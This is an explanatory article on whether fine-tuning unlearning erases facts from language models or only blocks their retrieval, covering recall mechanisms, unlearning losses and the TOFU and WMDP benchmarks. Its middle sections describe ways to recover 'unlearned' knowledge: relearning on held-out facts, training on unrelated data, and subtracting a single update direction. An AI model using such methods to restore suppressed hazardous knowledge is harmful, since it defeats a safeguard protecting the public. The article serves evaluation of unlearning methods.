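# Does Fine-Tuning Unlearning Erase Facts from a Language Model or Block a Shared Way of Retrieving Them?

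## How does a language model store and retrieve facts, and how is it trained to forget them?

Unlearning is the attempt to make a trained language model lose chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities. That knowledge might be one person's private details, the text of a copyrighted novel, or laboratory know-how that would help someone build a biological weapon. Privacy law adds some urgency, since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data. A language model stores its knowledge in billions of numerical weights, which training adjusted all together, so there is no single record to delete as there would be in a database.

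The surest way to remove unwanted facts from a language model is to retrain it without the documents that contain them, but that repeats the most expensive step in building it. Most practical methods therefore use fine-tuning, which briefly continues the finished model's training with an objective that penalises the unwanted answers. Afterwards the model usually stops giving those answers, but studies of the internals of such models report that the facts often survive in the weights.

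### A question on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, has 32 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B has 36. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a highly probable token becomes the next token in the text.

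Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which calls for the continuation "Apple". Each layer does two things to the vectors. Attention moves information between positions. The vector at "by" can take in material from the vectors at "Beats" and "Music", but never the reverse, because each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward layer) then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there, so at any one position a layer computes

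x′ = x + a + m

where x is the vector that enters the layer, a is what attention adds, m is what the MLP layer adds, and x′ is the vector that goes on to the next layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Because the contributions simply add up, an experimenter can delete or swap one of them and watch what happens to the answer. Most of the evidence about factual recall comes from doing exactly that.

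The word "Apple" does not appear in the prompt, so the model must produce it from its weights. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) traces the steps in an idealised example, "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head (one of several units in the attention part of a layer) carries the information *Michael* to the position of the token "Jordan". An MLP layer there combines the two names into a representation of the person and adds facts associated with him, such as that he plays basketball. A later attention head carries that fact to the last position, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

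### MLP layers as key-value memories

An MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function f between them. Call the rows of the first matrix keys (k₁, k₂ and so on) and the rows of the second matrix value vectors (v₁, v₂ and so on). Leaving aside bias terms and normalisation, the layer's output is then a weighted sum:

m = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ, where cᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the MLP layer. Each key and its value vector make up one MLP neuron. The product kᵢ · x measures how well the residual stream matches the key, f turns that match into a coefficient cᵢ, and the layer adds the value vector scaled by cᵢ. If f is ReLU, a common choice, a negative match gives a coefficient of zero and the neuron adds nothing. Llama models have a third matrix in each MLP layer, but *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong,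 Zou and colleagues, 2024) treats the first two together as the keys, so the formula has the same form.

The best-known evidence for interpreting the formula as a memory comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that produced the largest coefficients and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in the top layer had its largest coefficients on passages about television shows, and one in layer 13 on phrases that end in a range of times.

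The same researchers also computed which token each value vector would favour if it went straight to the output. In the upper layers, this token matched the actual next word of the key's strongest trigger passage in up to 3.5% of cases, a low rate but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. In the lower ten layers, the agreement was close to zero. The researchers suggest that those layers may work in a different vector space, in which case this method would be a poor test of their content. The direct evidence that value vectors hold readable content is therefore strongest in the upper layers.

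A value vector is a row of weights that stays the same for every prompt once training ends, whereas the model computes a new coefficient for each input. Researchers therefore interpret value vectors as storage and coefficients as access. Suppose a neuron's value vector pushes the residual stream towards "Apple". If its coefficient falls to zero on the Beats Music prompt, the neuron contributes nothing to the answer, but the vector is intact and would have its old effect if the coefficient rose again. Rewriting the value vector would change what the neuron adds at any nonzero coefficient.

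This reading has limits. The keys are weights too, and the pairing of a key with a value links Beats Music to Apple, so changing the keys also alters something that training stored. Beckmann notes that any matrix multiplication can be described in two mathematically equivalent ways, with the weights either detecting a pattern or supplying content. He proposes a test that might distinguish the two in a trained network, but has not yet run it. One fact also does not normally correspond to one neuron. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied in 2020, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. Despite these limits, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the decomposition into keys and values, as does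 much of the research on unlearning.

### The two stages of factual recall

An MLP layer works on one position at a time, but the answer to a question has to appear at the end of the prompt, so information from earlier positions must move there. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this movement in two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). The Beats Music prompt is one of their examples. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

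They first blocked attention from the last position to the tokens that name the subject, over a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35% to 45% at earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject.

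Geva and colleagues next examined what the subject's vector contains by then. They projected it onto the vocabulary and checked how many of its top 50 tokens occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included *Marvel*, *Stark* and *armor*. When they switched off the MLPs in ten consecutive early layers, the share fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they switched off attention instead. They call this first stage enrichment. In it, early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token, whatever the question is.

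The second stage is extraction. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the correct answer was the top token in attention's update to the last position in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. Attention does more than copy the answer from the subject's vector, since the correct token ranked only about thousandth there on average.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) find the same two stages, which they call fact lookup and attribute extraction, in three newer models: Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Using a dataset of athletes and their sports, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. They took the layers where accuracy rose steeply to be where lookup happens.

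The retrieval pathway is the whole sequence from the subject's tokens to the answer. Some of its parts serve a single subject and others serve many. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) distinguishes subject heads, which extract attributes of the subject regardless of the relation, from relation heads, which promote many candidate answers of the right type, largely regardless of the subject. Attention heads also seem to store some facts. Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights mapped the subject to the answer for 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% of those in GPT-J. Inspecting only the MLP value vectors would miss any facts stored in these heads.

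### Activation patching and parameter restoration

Much of the later work relies on activation patching, which means copying an internal state from one run or model into another to see what that state causes. In a common version, the experimenter runs a prompt normally and saves the internal states, then runs it again with random noise added to the subject's token vectors, so that the model loses track of the subject. During a further noisy run the experimenter puts back one saved state, say the output of the fifth MLP layer at the subject's last token. The resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer is the indirect effect of that state:

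indirect effect = p(correct answer, state restored) − p(correct answer, state not restored)

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied this procedure to 17 models. In the GPT and Llama families, early MLP layers had large effects, in line with the two-stage account. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. The evidence was mixed, because cutting those attention layers out of the restored run barely reduced the effect. The team then ran a cruder test, blocking the outputs of whole groups of layers, and concluded that attention does contribute more than the MLP layers in Qwen. The four models they describe in detail have at most 1.5 billion weights, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

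In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) report a different complication, that retrieving a fact usually takes several layers, which are not always consecutive. For 2,000 facts in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for a path, meaning a minimal set of layers that must process the subject for the model to answer correctly. They fed the other layers activations from a different subject, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel, and kept only the layers whose loss spoiled the answer. The subject's vector was ready early, on average by layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen. The paths averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial token vector, and 33.1% of the Llama paths and 78.6% of the Qwen paths skipped at least one layer.

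When Hochman and colleagues extended their search to deeper layers, they found a second path to the same answer for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. They regard these figures as a lower bound because their search was not exhaustive. They also acknowledge that the second paths may be leftovers of training that the model never uses in an ordinary run. Still, a fact that a model can reach by several paths is harder to remove than it would be if it were stored in one layer, and blocking the usual path may not block the others.

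In unlearning research, the two runs come from the original model and the unlearned model. The experimenter gives both the same question, then copies states such as MLP coefficients or attention outputs from the original into the unlearned one. If the lost answer returns, the copied states were part of what had changed. This result needs careful interpretation, however, because the copied states reflect everything the original model computed up to that point, possibly including the fact itself.

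Parameter restoration works on weights instead of states. The experimenter resets chosen weights of the unlearned model, for example the value vectors of five neighbouring layers, to their values before unlearning and leaves the rest unchanged. If the damage was in those weights, the model should produce the original answer again. Hong and colleagues patch coefficients and attention outputs and restore value vectors to separate changes in how the model accesses facts from changes in how it stores them.

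### Training a model to forget

An unlearning task uses a forget set, which holds the content the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds data on which its behaviour should not change. A reference model, trained without the forget set, shows how a model behaves when it has never learned the facts. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to define the strictest standard, exact unlearning. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned model's weights follow the same probability distribution as those of a model trained with the original procedure on the retained data alone. Matching the reference model's answers on a finite list of prompts does not meet that standard.

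The term "reference model" can mislead readers of the literature. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the original model, before any unlearning, and calls the model trained without the forget set the "retrained model".

Fine-tuning methods differ mainly in their loss, the quantity that training reduces. In the formulas below, p(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y after prompt x, and p₀(y|x) is the same probability under the original model.

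**Gradient ascent** turns ordinary training around. Ordinary training raises the log-probability of the correct text, and gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set:

L(GA) = average over the forget set of log p(y|x)

Gradient ascent rewards any fall in the probability of the forget-set answers, without limit. Zhang and colleagues trace its main weakness to this. The logarithm of the probability has no lower bound, and training keeps changing the weights about as strongly after an answer has become very improbable as it did before. In their experiments, the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output became gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

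**Gradient difference** adds an ordinary training term for the retain set, with a weight λ that sets its importance:

L(GD) = L(GA) − λ × average over the retain set of log p(y|x)

The unlearning objective trains the model to assign low probability to the answers in the forget set and high probability to those in the retain set. The retain term protects only the knowledge that the retain set represents.

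**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** changes the forget term itself. Let r = p(y|x) / p₀(y|x), the current probability of the unwanted answer relative to its probability in the original model. The loss is

L(NPO) = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + rᵝ)

where β is a positive constant. NPO rewards pushing unwanted answers below their original probability, and the reward shrinks as they fall. Differentiating the loss shows how. Each example's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). That factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 1, it has dropped to about 0.18 by the time the answer is a tenth as probable as before. As β approaches zero the factor stays near 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that divergence under NPO is exponentially slower, and in practice they often combine it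 with a retain term.

NPO is adapted from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains models on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. NPO uses only the rejected answer. Unlearning studies also use DPO itself, which needs a preferred substitute for the true answer, such as "I don't know".

**Representation misdirection (RMU)** ignores the answer and works on the residual stream at a chosen layer. Let h be the internal state at a token in the model under training and h₀ the same state in the original model. Let u be a random direction, fixed in advance, and s a number that sets the length of the target vector:

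L(RMU) = average over forget tokens of ‖h − s·u‖² + α × average over retain tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

RMU trains a model's internal states to match an arbitrary vector on forget-set text and to stay close to the original states on retain-set text, and α sets the balance between the two. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) and *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) both describe adaptive RMU, a variant that ties the vector's length, s, to the size of the original states.

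All four losses measure either the model's output probabilities or its states at one layer on given inputs, and none has a term for where a fact is stored in the weights. A model can reach a low loss by overwriting value vectors or by keeping their coefficients small, and the loss does not distinguish between the two. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern that this kind of indirect supervision may allow many different configurations of the weights that satisfy the objective. Determining what happens to a fact therefore requires examining the inside of the trained model as well as the formulas.

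### The TOFU and WMDP benchmarks

TOFU, one of two benchmarks that recur throughout this research, consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have read about them elsewhere, and researchers can build a reference model by fine-tuning only on the remaining authors. TOFU's forget quality score compares the unlearned model with this reference model, and its model utility score measures performance on everything else.

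A limitation of TOFU is that its facts enter the model through a brief fine-tuning, whereas most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, the long first training on huge text collections. For this reason, Hong and colleagues chose well-known concepts such as Harry Potter and trained two models to forget them, using passages from one model's pre-training corpus and from a replica of the other's.

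*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of around 4,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous instructions, Li, Pan and colleagues left out the most sensitive material and asked about precursors to dangerous knowledge, components of it, or topics close to it. A successful unlearning method should lower a model's accuracy on these questions while roughly preserving its scores on general tests such as MMLU, which covers a broad range of academic subjects. The paper also introduced the unlearning method that later work calls RMU.

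WMDP has no ready-made reference model. A model learns hazardous biology from an unknown number of textbooks, articles and web pages, and Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can omit some of the records from which the model learned a fact.

### Erasure and displacement

Erasure is the removal of a fact from the weights, so that the model is no more likely to produce it than a model that never learned it. Even a model that never read about Beats Music might sometimes guess "Apple", so erasure doesn't require that the unlearned model never give that answer. Erasure is a weaker requirement than exact unlearning, which constrains the distribution of every weight.

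Displacement is a change in how a model retrieves facts that leaves what the weights store largely intact. In the MLP formula, the value vectors that favour "Apple" survive, but the Beats Music prompt no longer gives them large coefficients, or attention no longer carries their contribution to the last position. Xu and colleagues use the broader term "behavioural suppression" for any intervention that blocks an output but may leave the underlying influence recoverable.

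Both outcomes involve changed weights, because fine-tuning can alter coefficients only by altering the keys or something earlier in the network. A change in the weights therefore does not prove erasure. Fine-tuning might also do both, rewriting some value vectors and leaving others intact but unused. Displacement might lower the coefficients for a single subject only, or it might disturb a shared pathway, a part of the retrieval pathway on which many facts depend, and so affect all of them at once.

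## What would erasure predict, and what would displacement predict?

The idea that unlearning blocks facts instead of erasing them combines three claims, and evidence for one of them is not always evidence for the others:

- Claim A (survival): the weights still contain the fact.
- Claim B (retrieval): the unlearning update changed how the model retrieves the fact.
- Claim C (sharing): the changed part of the retrieval pathway is one that many facts use.

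Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal, the opposite of claim A. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but imagine a world in which it was 1949. If unlearning fully removed the fact, the final weights would not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Removal is then complete if and only if

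I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. It is also strict, because even a trace too faint to produce the right answer counts as survival.

A fact can survive without any change to retrieval. A model might retrieve "Apple" as before and then replace it with "I don't know" in its last layers. Or training might overwrite the fact on its usual path but leave a second path intact, like those Hochman and colleagues found. In both cases, claim A is true and claims B and C are false.

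If the update lowers only the coefficients that a question about Beats Music produces, claim B is true and claim C is false. Claim C implies claim B, but neither implies that the fact survives, because training can both disturb retrieval and overwrite the fact.

### A toy example with three facts

A fact's margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer, so the model answers correctly when the margin is above zero. In a hypothetical example, three facts each have a margin of 3.

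Suppose unlearning makes one shared update that lowers every margin by 4. All three margins fall to −1, and the model gets every question wrong. Retraining the model on fact 1 alone then undoes half of the shared update. All three margins rise to +1, so the model also answers the questions about facts 2 and 3 correctly, even though it was not retrained on them.

If unlearning erases the facts, each margin falls to 0, a tie between right and wrong answers, as in a reference model. Retraining on fact 1 then teaches the model that fact again, while the margins for the other two stay at 0.

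A failed recovery does not prove erasure, because the retraining may undo too little of the shared update. In a mixed case, each fact's own margin has fallen from 3 to 1 and the shared update still subtracts 4, which leaves the margins at −3. If the retraining undoes half of the shared update, the margins rise only to −1 and no facts are recovered. Undoing all of it would raise them to +1.

Unlearning can also hide surviving facts behind a separate block for each one. If it pushes the model towards a different wrong answer for each question, removing the block on fact 1 does not make facts 2 and 3 retrievable.

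| Case | Each fact's own margin | After unlearning | Facts 2 and 3 after retraining on fact 1 | Facts 2 and 3 after removing any shared update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared displacement | 3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Separate blocks | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | −3 | −1 | +1 |

### The toy as a linear memory

A simple kind of memory reproduces these numbers. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces it to Teuvo Kohonen, who in 1972 defined a memory as a sum of products of keys and targets. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) uses such sums to model the weight matrices of transformers. For three facts, the memory is

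M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ

Each term is a matrix that turns a question q into vᵢ scaled by kᵢ · q, as in the MLP formula without its non-linear function.

Let the question about fact i be qᵢ = kᵢ + μ. The vector kᵢ is specific to the fact, and μ is common to all the questions, perhaps because they have the same wording. All these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The shared update adds one term to the memory:

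M′ = M + bμᵀ, so that M′qᵢ = vᵢ + b

The value vᵢ gives the right answer a score of 3, and b gives a score of 4 to one wrong answer, such as "I don't know". The margin is 3 − 4 = −1.

Gradient training on fact 1 applies a correction along q₁, split equally between k₁ and μ. When the question about fact 1 produces its original output again, the shared term has shrunk to b/2, and facts 2 and 3 have margins of 3 − 2 = +1. Fact 1's margin returns to 3 because the training also adjusts fact 1's own entry, which the simpler version above leaves out.

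The shared update shrinks by exactly half because kᵢ and μ have equal lengths. More generally, let μ account for a fraction ρ of each question's squared length. Retraining on n facts until they produce their original outputs then undoes this fraction of the shared update:

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, retraining on one fact undoes a tenth of the update and leaves the other facts at 3 − 3.6 = −0.6. Retraining on ten facts undoes 53% of the update and raises the others to about +1.1. A recovery test can therefore fail because the retraining set is too small, even if every fact is intact.

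In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) simulated a related memory with an added normalisation step to study ordinary fine-tuning on new facts. They found a similar dependence on the number of retrained facts. Fine-tuning cut accuracy on 128 old facts to 17% at its lowest point. Mixing 16 of the old facts into the training raised that low point to 50% for the others, but mixing in only one had almost no effect. The model soon answered that one through the fact's own key, and training on it then stopped correcting the shared change.

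The same simulation gives a realistic version of the mixed case. Palit and colleagues split each old fact's movement exactly into a common shift, written along the shared part of the keys, and an individual displacement. Removing the shared part of the update when accuracy was lowest raised accuracy from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 training steps, the same edit raised it from 55% to only 91%, because damage to individual facts had accumulated.

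The toy model cannot test claim B. Its scores are the same whether the term bμᵀ represents a disturbance of retrieval or a late layer that adds "I don't know" after the language model has retrieved the answer. Distinguishing the two requires patching or restoring particular parts of the language model.

### Recovery of held-out facts

If a shared update hides intact facts, retraining on some of them should bring back others. To test this, Deeb and Roger randomly split the forget set into T, for retraining, and V, for testing. The facts must be independent, so that nobody could work out the facts in V from those in T. If the retrained model answers the questions in V correctly, the information must have come from its weights, and claim A is true. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy in models that had unlearned facts learned in pre-training.

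Accuracy on V might also rise because T leaks information about V. To test for this, Deeb and Roger check that training on T does not raise accuracy on V in a model that never learned either part. Alternatively, retraining might only teach the model to give the right kind of answer. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, Palit and colleagues saw accuracy on old facts rise from 87% to about 93% early in fine-tuning on unrelated new facts. For every fact that became correct, the model had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but below some continuation that was not an answer. Such a rise still shows that the facts survived, but it is weak evidence about what unlearning did to retrieval.

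Recovery is weaker evidence for claim C, because it can happen without any shared update. Stone and Jupp (2007) prove this in *Free-Lunch Learning* for a linear network that learns two sets of associations, then partly forgets both when random noise shifts its weights. Retraining on one set moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies that set. The original weights also satisfy it, so the move brings the network closer to them and usually improves performance on the other set. The probability of an improvement averages 0.68 in a network with two weights and approaches 1 in large networks if the two sets grow in proportion to the number of weights.

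With noise of a fixed size, the expected improvement per held-out association is n₂/n, where n₂ is the number of retrained associations and n is the number of weights. Retraining on 90 associations gives 0.90 in a network with 100 weights and 0.09 in one with 1,000. Stone (2007), in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, adds that held-out associations improve only if the constraints they place on the weights are not perpendicular to those from the retrained associations. In the toy model, this means the questions must overlap.

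In the toy model, the overlap can produce recovery even if the blocks are separate. Suppose unlearning wrote the same wrong answer b onto k₁, k₂ and k₃ individually and left μ alone. The three questions would get the same scores as under the shared update. Retraining on fact 1 would again lift facts 2 and 3 to +1, because the retraining itself writes along μ.

Training on unrelated material can also revive lost associations. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, trained a small network on 100 pairs of patterns, disturbed it by training on five new pairs, and then trained it on five more. After one pass through the last five, performance on the original pairs had improved in 63.4% of 380 runs, but after five passes it had improved in fewer than half. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report a much larger effect in unlearned language models: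 training on unrelated data almost completely restored the earlier performance.

Unrelated data cannot teach the lost facts, so these revivals still support claim A. But they mean that a test of claim C needs a control model retrained on new material of the same size and format. Stone and Jupp prove that, in their linear network, learning a new set restores less on average than relearning part of the old one. The extra recovery from relearning would show that the forgotten facts have something in common, though it could still come from overlapping questions rather than the unlearning update.

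Recovery can fail even when all the information is preserved. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) shrink all the weights of another linear network by the same factor, so multiplying them by a single number would restore everything. Retraining on some associations then increases the average error on the others. However, they measure squared error, and in the toy model uniform shrinkage would leave every margin positive.

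### Damage to unrelated facts

An update to a shared pathway should also affect facts outside the forget set. If the toy example had a fourth fact, with the question q₄ = k₄ + μ and a margin of 3, the shared update would lower its margin to −1 as well. If its question contained only half as much of μ, the margin would fall to +1, so the model would still answer correctly and an accuracy test would miss the damage. Separate blocks on k₁, k₂ and k₃ would leave the fourth fact's margin at 3. Damage to other facts is therefore a better test of claim C than recovery is, but it does not show whether the forgotten facts survive.

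Erasure can cause such damage too. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) notes that the keys in a transformer are dense and overlap, so recalling one memory mixes in values from others. Deleting a value would then alter the answers to other questions that draw on it. Unlearning can also harm a model generally, as when gradient ascent causes catastrophic collapse. The pattern of damage is therefore more informative than the total. Claim C predicts the largest losses for facts that the model retrieves in ways most similar to the forgotten ones.

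Finding no damage does not refute claim C, because the retain term may have repaired any damage, or the pathway may serve only the forget set. The effect also depends on which answers the facts have. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned their simulated memory on new facts whose answers all came from one half of the vocabulary. Old facts with answers in the other half collapsed, while the common shift largely spared old facts with answers in the same half as the new ones. Even at the low point, the correct answer still ranked first within its own half of the vocabulary for 93% of the collapsed facts.

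### Restoration by removing one direction

In the toy example, the shared update is the single term bμᵀ, and subtracting it returns all three margins to 3 without retraining. A matrix of this form can only add one vector, b, in varying amounts, so it cannot supply three different answers. If removing such a term restores many facts with different answers, the information that distinguishes them must have survived unlearning.

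The test needs many facts because removing part of an update also moves the weights back towards the original model. If unlearning had erased only fact 1, the update would be −v₁k₁ᵀ, which is also a single term. Subtracting it would restore the erased fact from the original weights.

Palit and colleagues tried this kind of edit on OLMo 2 1B after ordinary fine-tuning on invented people had reduced its accuracy on old facts from 87% to 28%. They took the update to each of 112 weight matrices and subtracted its top singular component, the single term that accounts for the largest share of the change. Accuracy rose to 77%, while subtracting a random term of the same size left it at 28%. The argument from a single term is weaker here than in the toy example, because 112 terms spread over 16 layers can carry more than one vector.

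In a second run that used real products, Palit and colleagues tested whether the edit had simply undone the training. They compared edited and unedited models with equal accuracy on the new facts. At 34% accuracy on the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts, against 73% for the unedited one.

Successful removal supports claim A and is compatible with claim C, but it does not by itself establish sharing. Writing the same wrong answer onto three separate keys would also produce a single-term update, b(k₁ + k₂ + k₃)ᵀ. An experimenter therefore also has to check which inputs the removed direction responds to. In the simulated memory, the removed direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with μ at the low point. Later in training, the similarity dropped to 0.11 and the edit stopped helping, so a failed removal can mean that the experimenter removed the wrong direction.

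The location of the update does not settle claim B either. In a small transformer without MLP layers, Palit and colleagues restored one group of weights at a time. The attention weights that write content into the residual stream accounted for 84% of the common shift, and those that decide which tokens to attend to accounted for 11%. So the shift was mostly in the kind of weights that store associations, yet subtracting it brought the old facts back.

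### Relearning faster than a reference model learns

If the facts survive, an unlearned model should relearn them faster than a reference model learns them for the first time. In the toy model, this holds only when several facts are trained together. When only one fact is trained, the displaced model has to raise its margin from −1 to 3, while the reference model starts at 0.

With three facts, each question's correction affects its own output with weight 2 and each of the other two outputs with weight 1. An error common to all three outputs therefore shrinks at a rate of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, while errors that sum to zero across them shrink at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. The displaced model's only error is the common error b, which shrinks at the faster rate. The reference model has to learn three different answers, so its error is mostly the kind that shrinks at the slower rate.

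Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, made this comparison in two-layer networks that detect logical clauses, with each clause standing in for a fact. After gradient ascent, the networks relearned the target clause in a median of 7 epochs (passes through the training data). Student networks, trained to imitate the original on data without the target, needed 17. These students were the study's nearest equivalent to a reference model. Retraining on only the other clauses restored the target within 60 epochs in 46% of the gradient-ascent networks and in none of the students.

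Fast relearning is evidence for claim A, but it does not show where the model was blocked or whether the facts shared a pathway. The comparison also depends on how well the reference model otherwise matches the unlearned one. The students failed to recover the target even when the retraining data covered all the clauses, including the target. Kodama and colleagues suggest this may be because the students' new encoding had little room for another clause. Part of the students' slowness may therefore have a cause other than missing knowledge.

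Deeb and Roger point out that without a reference model, one cannot tell from the number of training steps needed to relearn a fact whether it was hidden or erased. Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because some unlearning methods are designed to make later fine-tuning slower or harder.

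## What did the first patching experiments on unlearned models find?

Two 2024 papers led by Yihuai Hong looked for forgotten facts inside unlearned models. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong and colleagues swapped internal states and weights between an original model and its unlearned copy to see which swaps restored the lost answers. A companion study measured how far unlearning had moved individual value vectors. Both papers conclude that fine-tuning suppresses facts but leaves them in the weights. These early results come from two models of modest size, and a September 2026 experiment has since exposed a weakness in the patching part of the argument.

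### Three repairs for an unlearned model

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned two models, a LLaMA model from Meta and an OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI, to forget concepts learned in pre-training, such as Harry Potter. They then tried to reverse the forgetting one component at a time.

The logic of the repairs follows from the formula for an MLP layer. Let cᵢ and vᵢ be the coefficients and value vectors of one layer in the original model, and c′ᵢ and v′ᵢ those in the unlearned model. The difference between the two outputs splits exactly into two sums:

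Σ cᵢvᵢ − Σ c′ᵢv′ᵢ = Σ (cᵢ − c′ᵢ)v′ᵢ + Σ cᵢ(vᵢ − v′ᵢ)

The sum with cᵢ − c′ᵢ comes from changes in how strongly neurons fire, and the sum with vᵢ − v′ᵢ comes from changes in what they write into the residual stream.

One repair copies the original model's coefficients into the unlearned model but keeps the unlearned model's value vectors, which removes the first sum at that layer. Another undoes any rewriting of stored content by restoring the original value vectors, while the unlearned model still computes its own coefficients. A third copies in the original attention states to test whether unlearning changed the information that moves between positions.

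Hong and colleagues measure the success of a repair with a knowledge recovery score. Let D be a distance between the outputs of two models on questions about the forgotten concept. The score is then

recovery = 1 − D(original, repaired) / D(original, unlearned)

A repair scores 0 if it changes nothing and 1 if it makes the outputs match the original model's. If it shrinks the distance between the two sets of outputs from 10 to 2, it scores 0.8. The score measures closeness to the original model's output, so it can rise before the repaired model gives the right answer.

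### The case for the last layers' coefficients

Restoring the value vectors recovered very little of the original output, while copying the coefficients recovered much more, especially in the last layers. Hong and colleagues therefore conclude that the MLP coefficients in the last layers are the main cause of the apparent forgetting.

The training objective makes this plausible. The losses in gradient ascent and NPO depend only on the probabilities of the answer tokens, which the last layers affect most directly. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied in 2020, the value vectors that best matched the next word were in the upper layers. Training could make "Hogwarts" improbable by lowering the coefficients of the vectors that promote it, without changing the earlier layers that connect Hogwarts with Harry Potter.

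The paper's conclusion is stronger in the conference proceedings than in a revision dated 15 October 2024. In the proceedings, Hong and colleagues write that the methods alter retrieval "rather than genuinely erasing" the knowledge. In the revision, they claim only that the altered retrieval provides "further evidence" that the methods do not erase it. The later wording fits the experiments better, because a copied state can restore an answer even if the unlearned model has permanently lost it.

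### Value vectors tied to a concept

The companion study, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024), examined stored content more directly. It searched LLaMA 2 7B and OLMo 7B for concept vectors, which are value vectors whose promoted tokens mostly belong to one concept. One such vector in LLaMA promotes *Harry*, *Hog*, *Row*, *Herm* and *wand*, and one in OLMo promotes *Olympics*, *medal*, *Rio* and *athletes*.

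Each model has 352,256 value vectors, too many to inspect by hand. The researchers used a simple score to discard 30% of the vectors in each layer, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge whether the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector related to a specific topic. They then reviewed the highest-scoring vectors themselves.

To check that a vector mattered, they added random noise to it and asked the model ten questions about its concept and questions about five other concepts. They kept the vector only if the noise changed the answers about its own concept much more than the other answers. This left 105 vectors in LLaMA and 180 in OLMo, all in the middle and upper layers.

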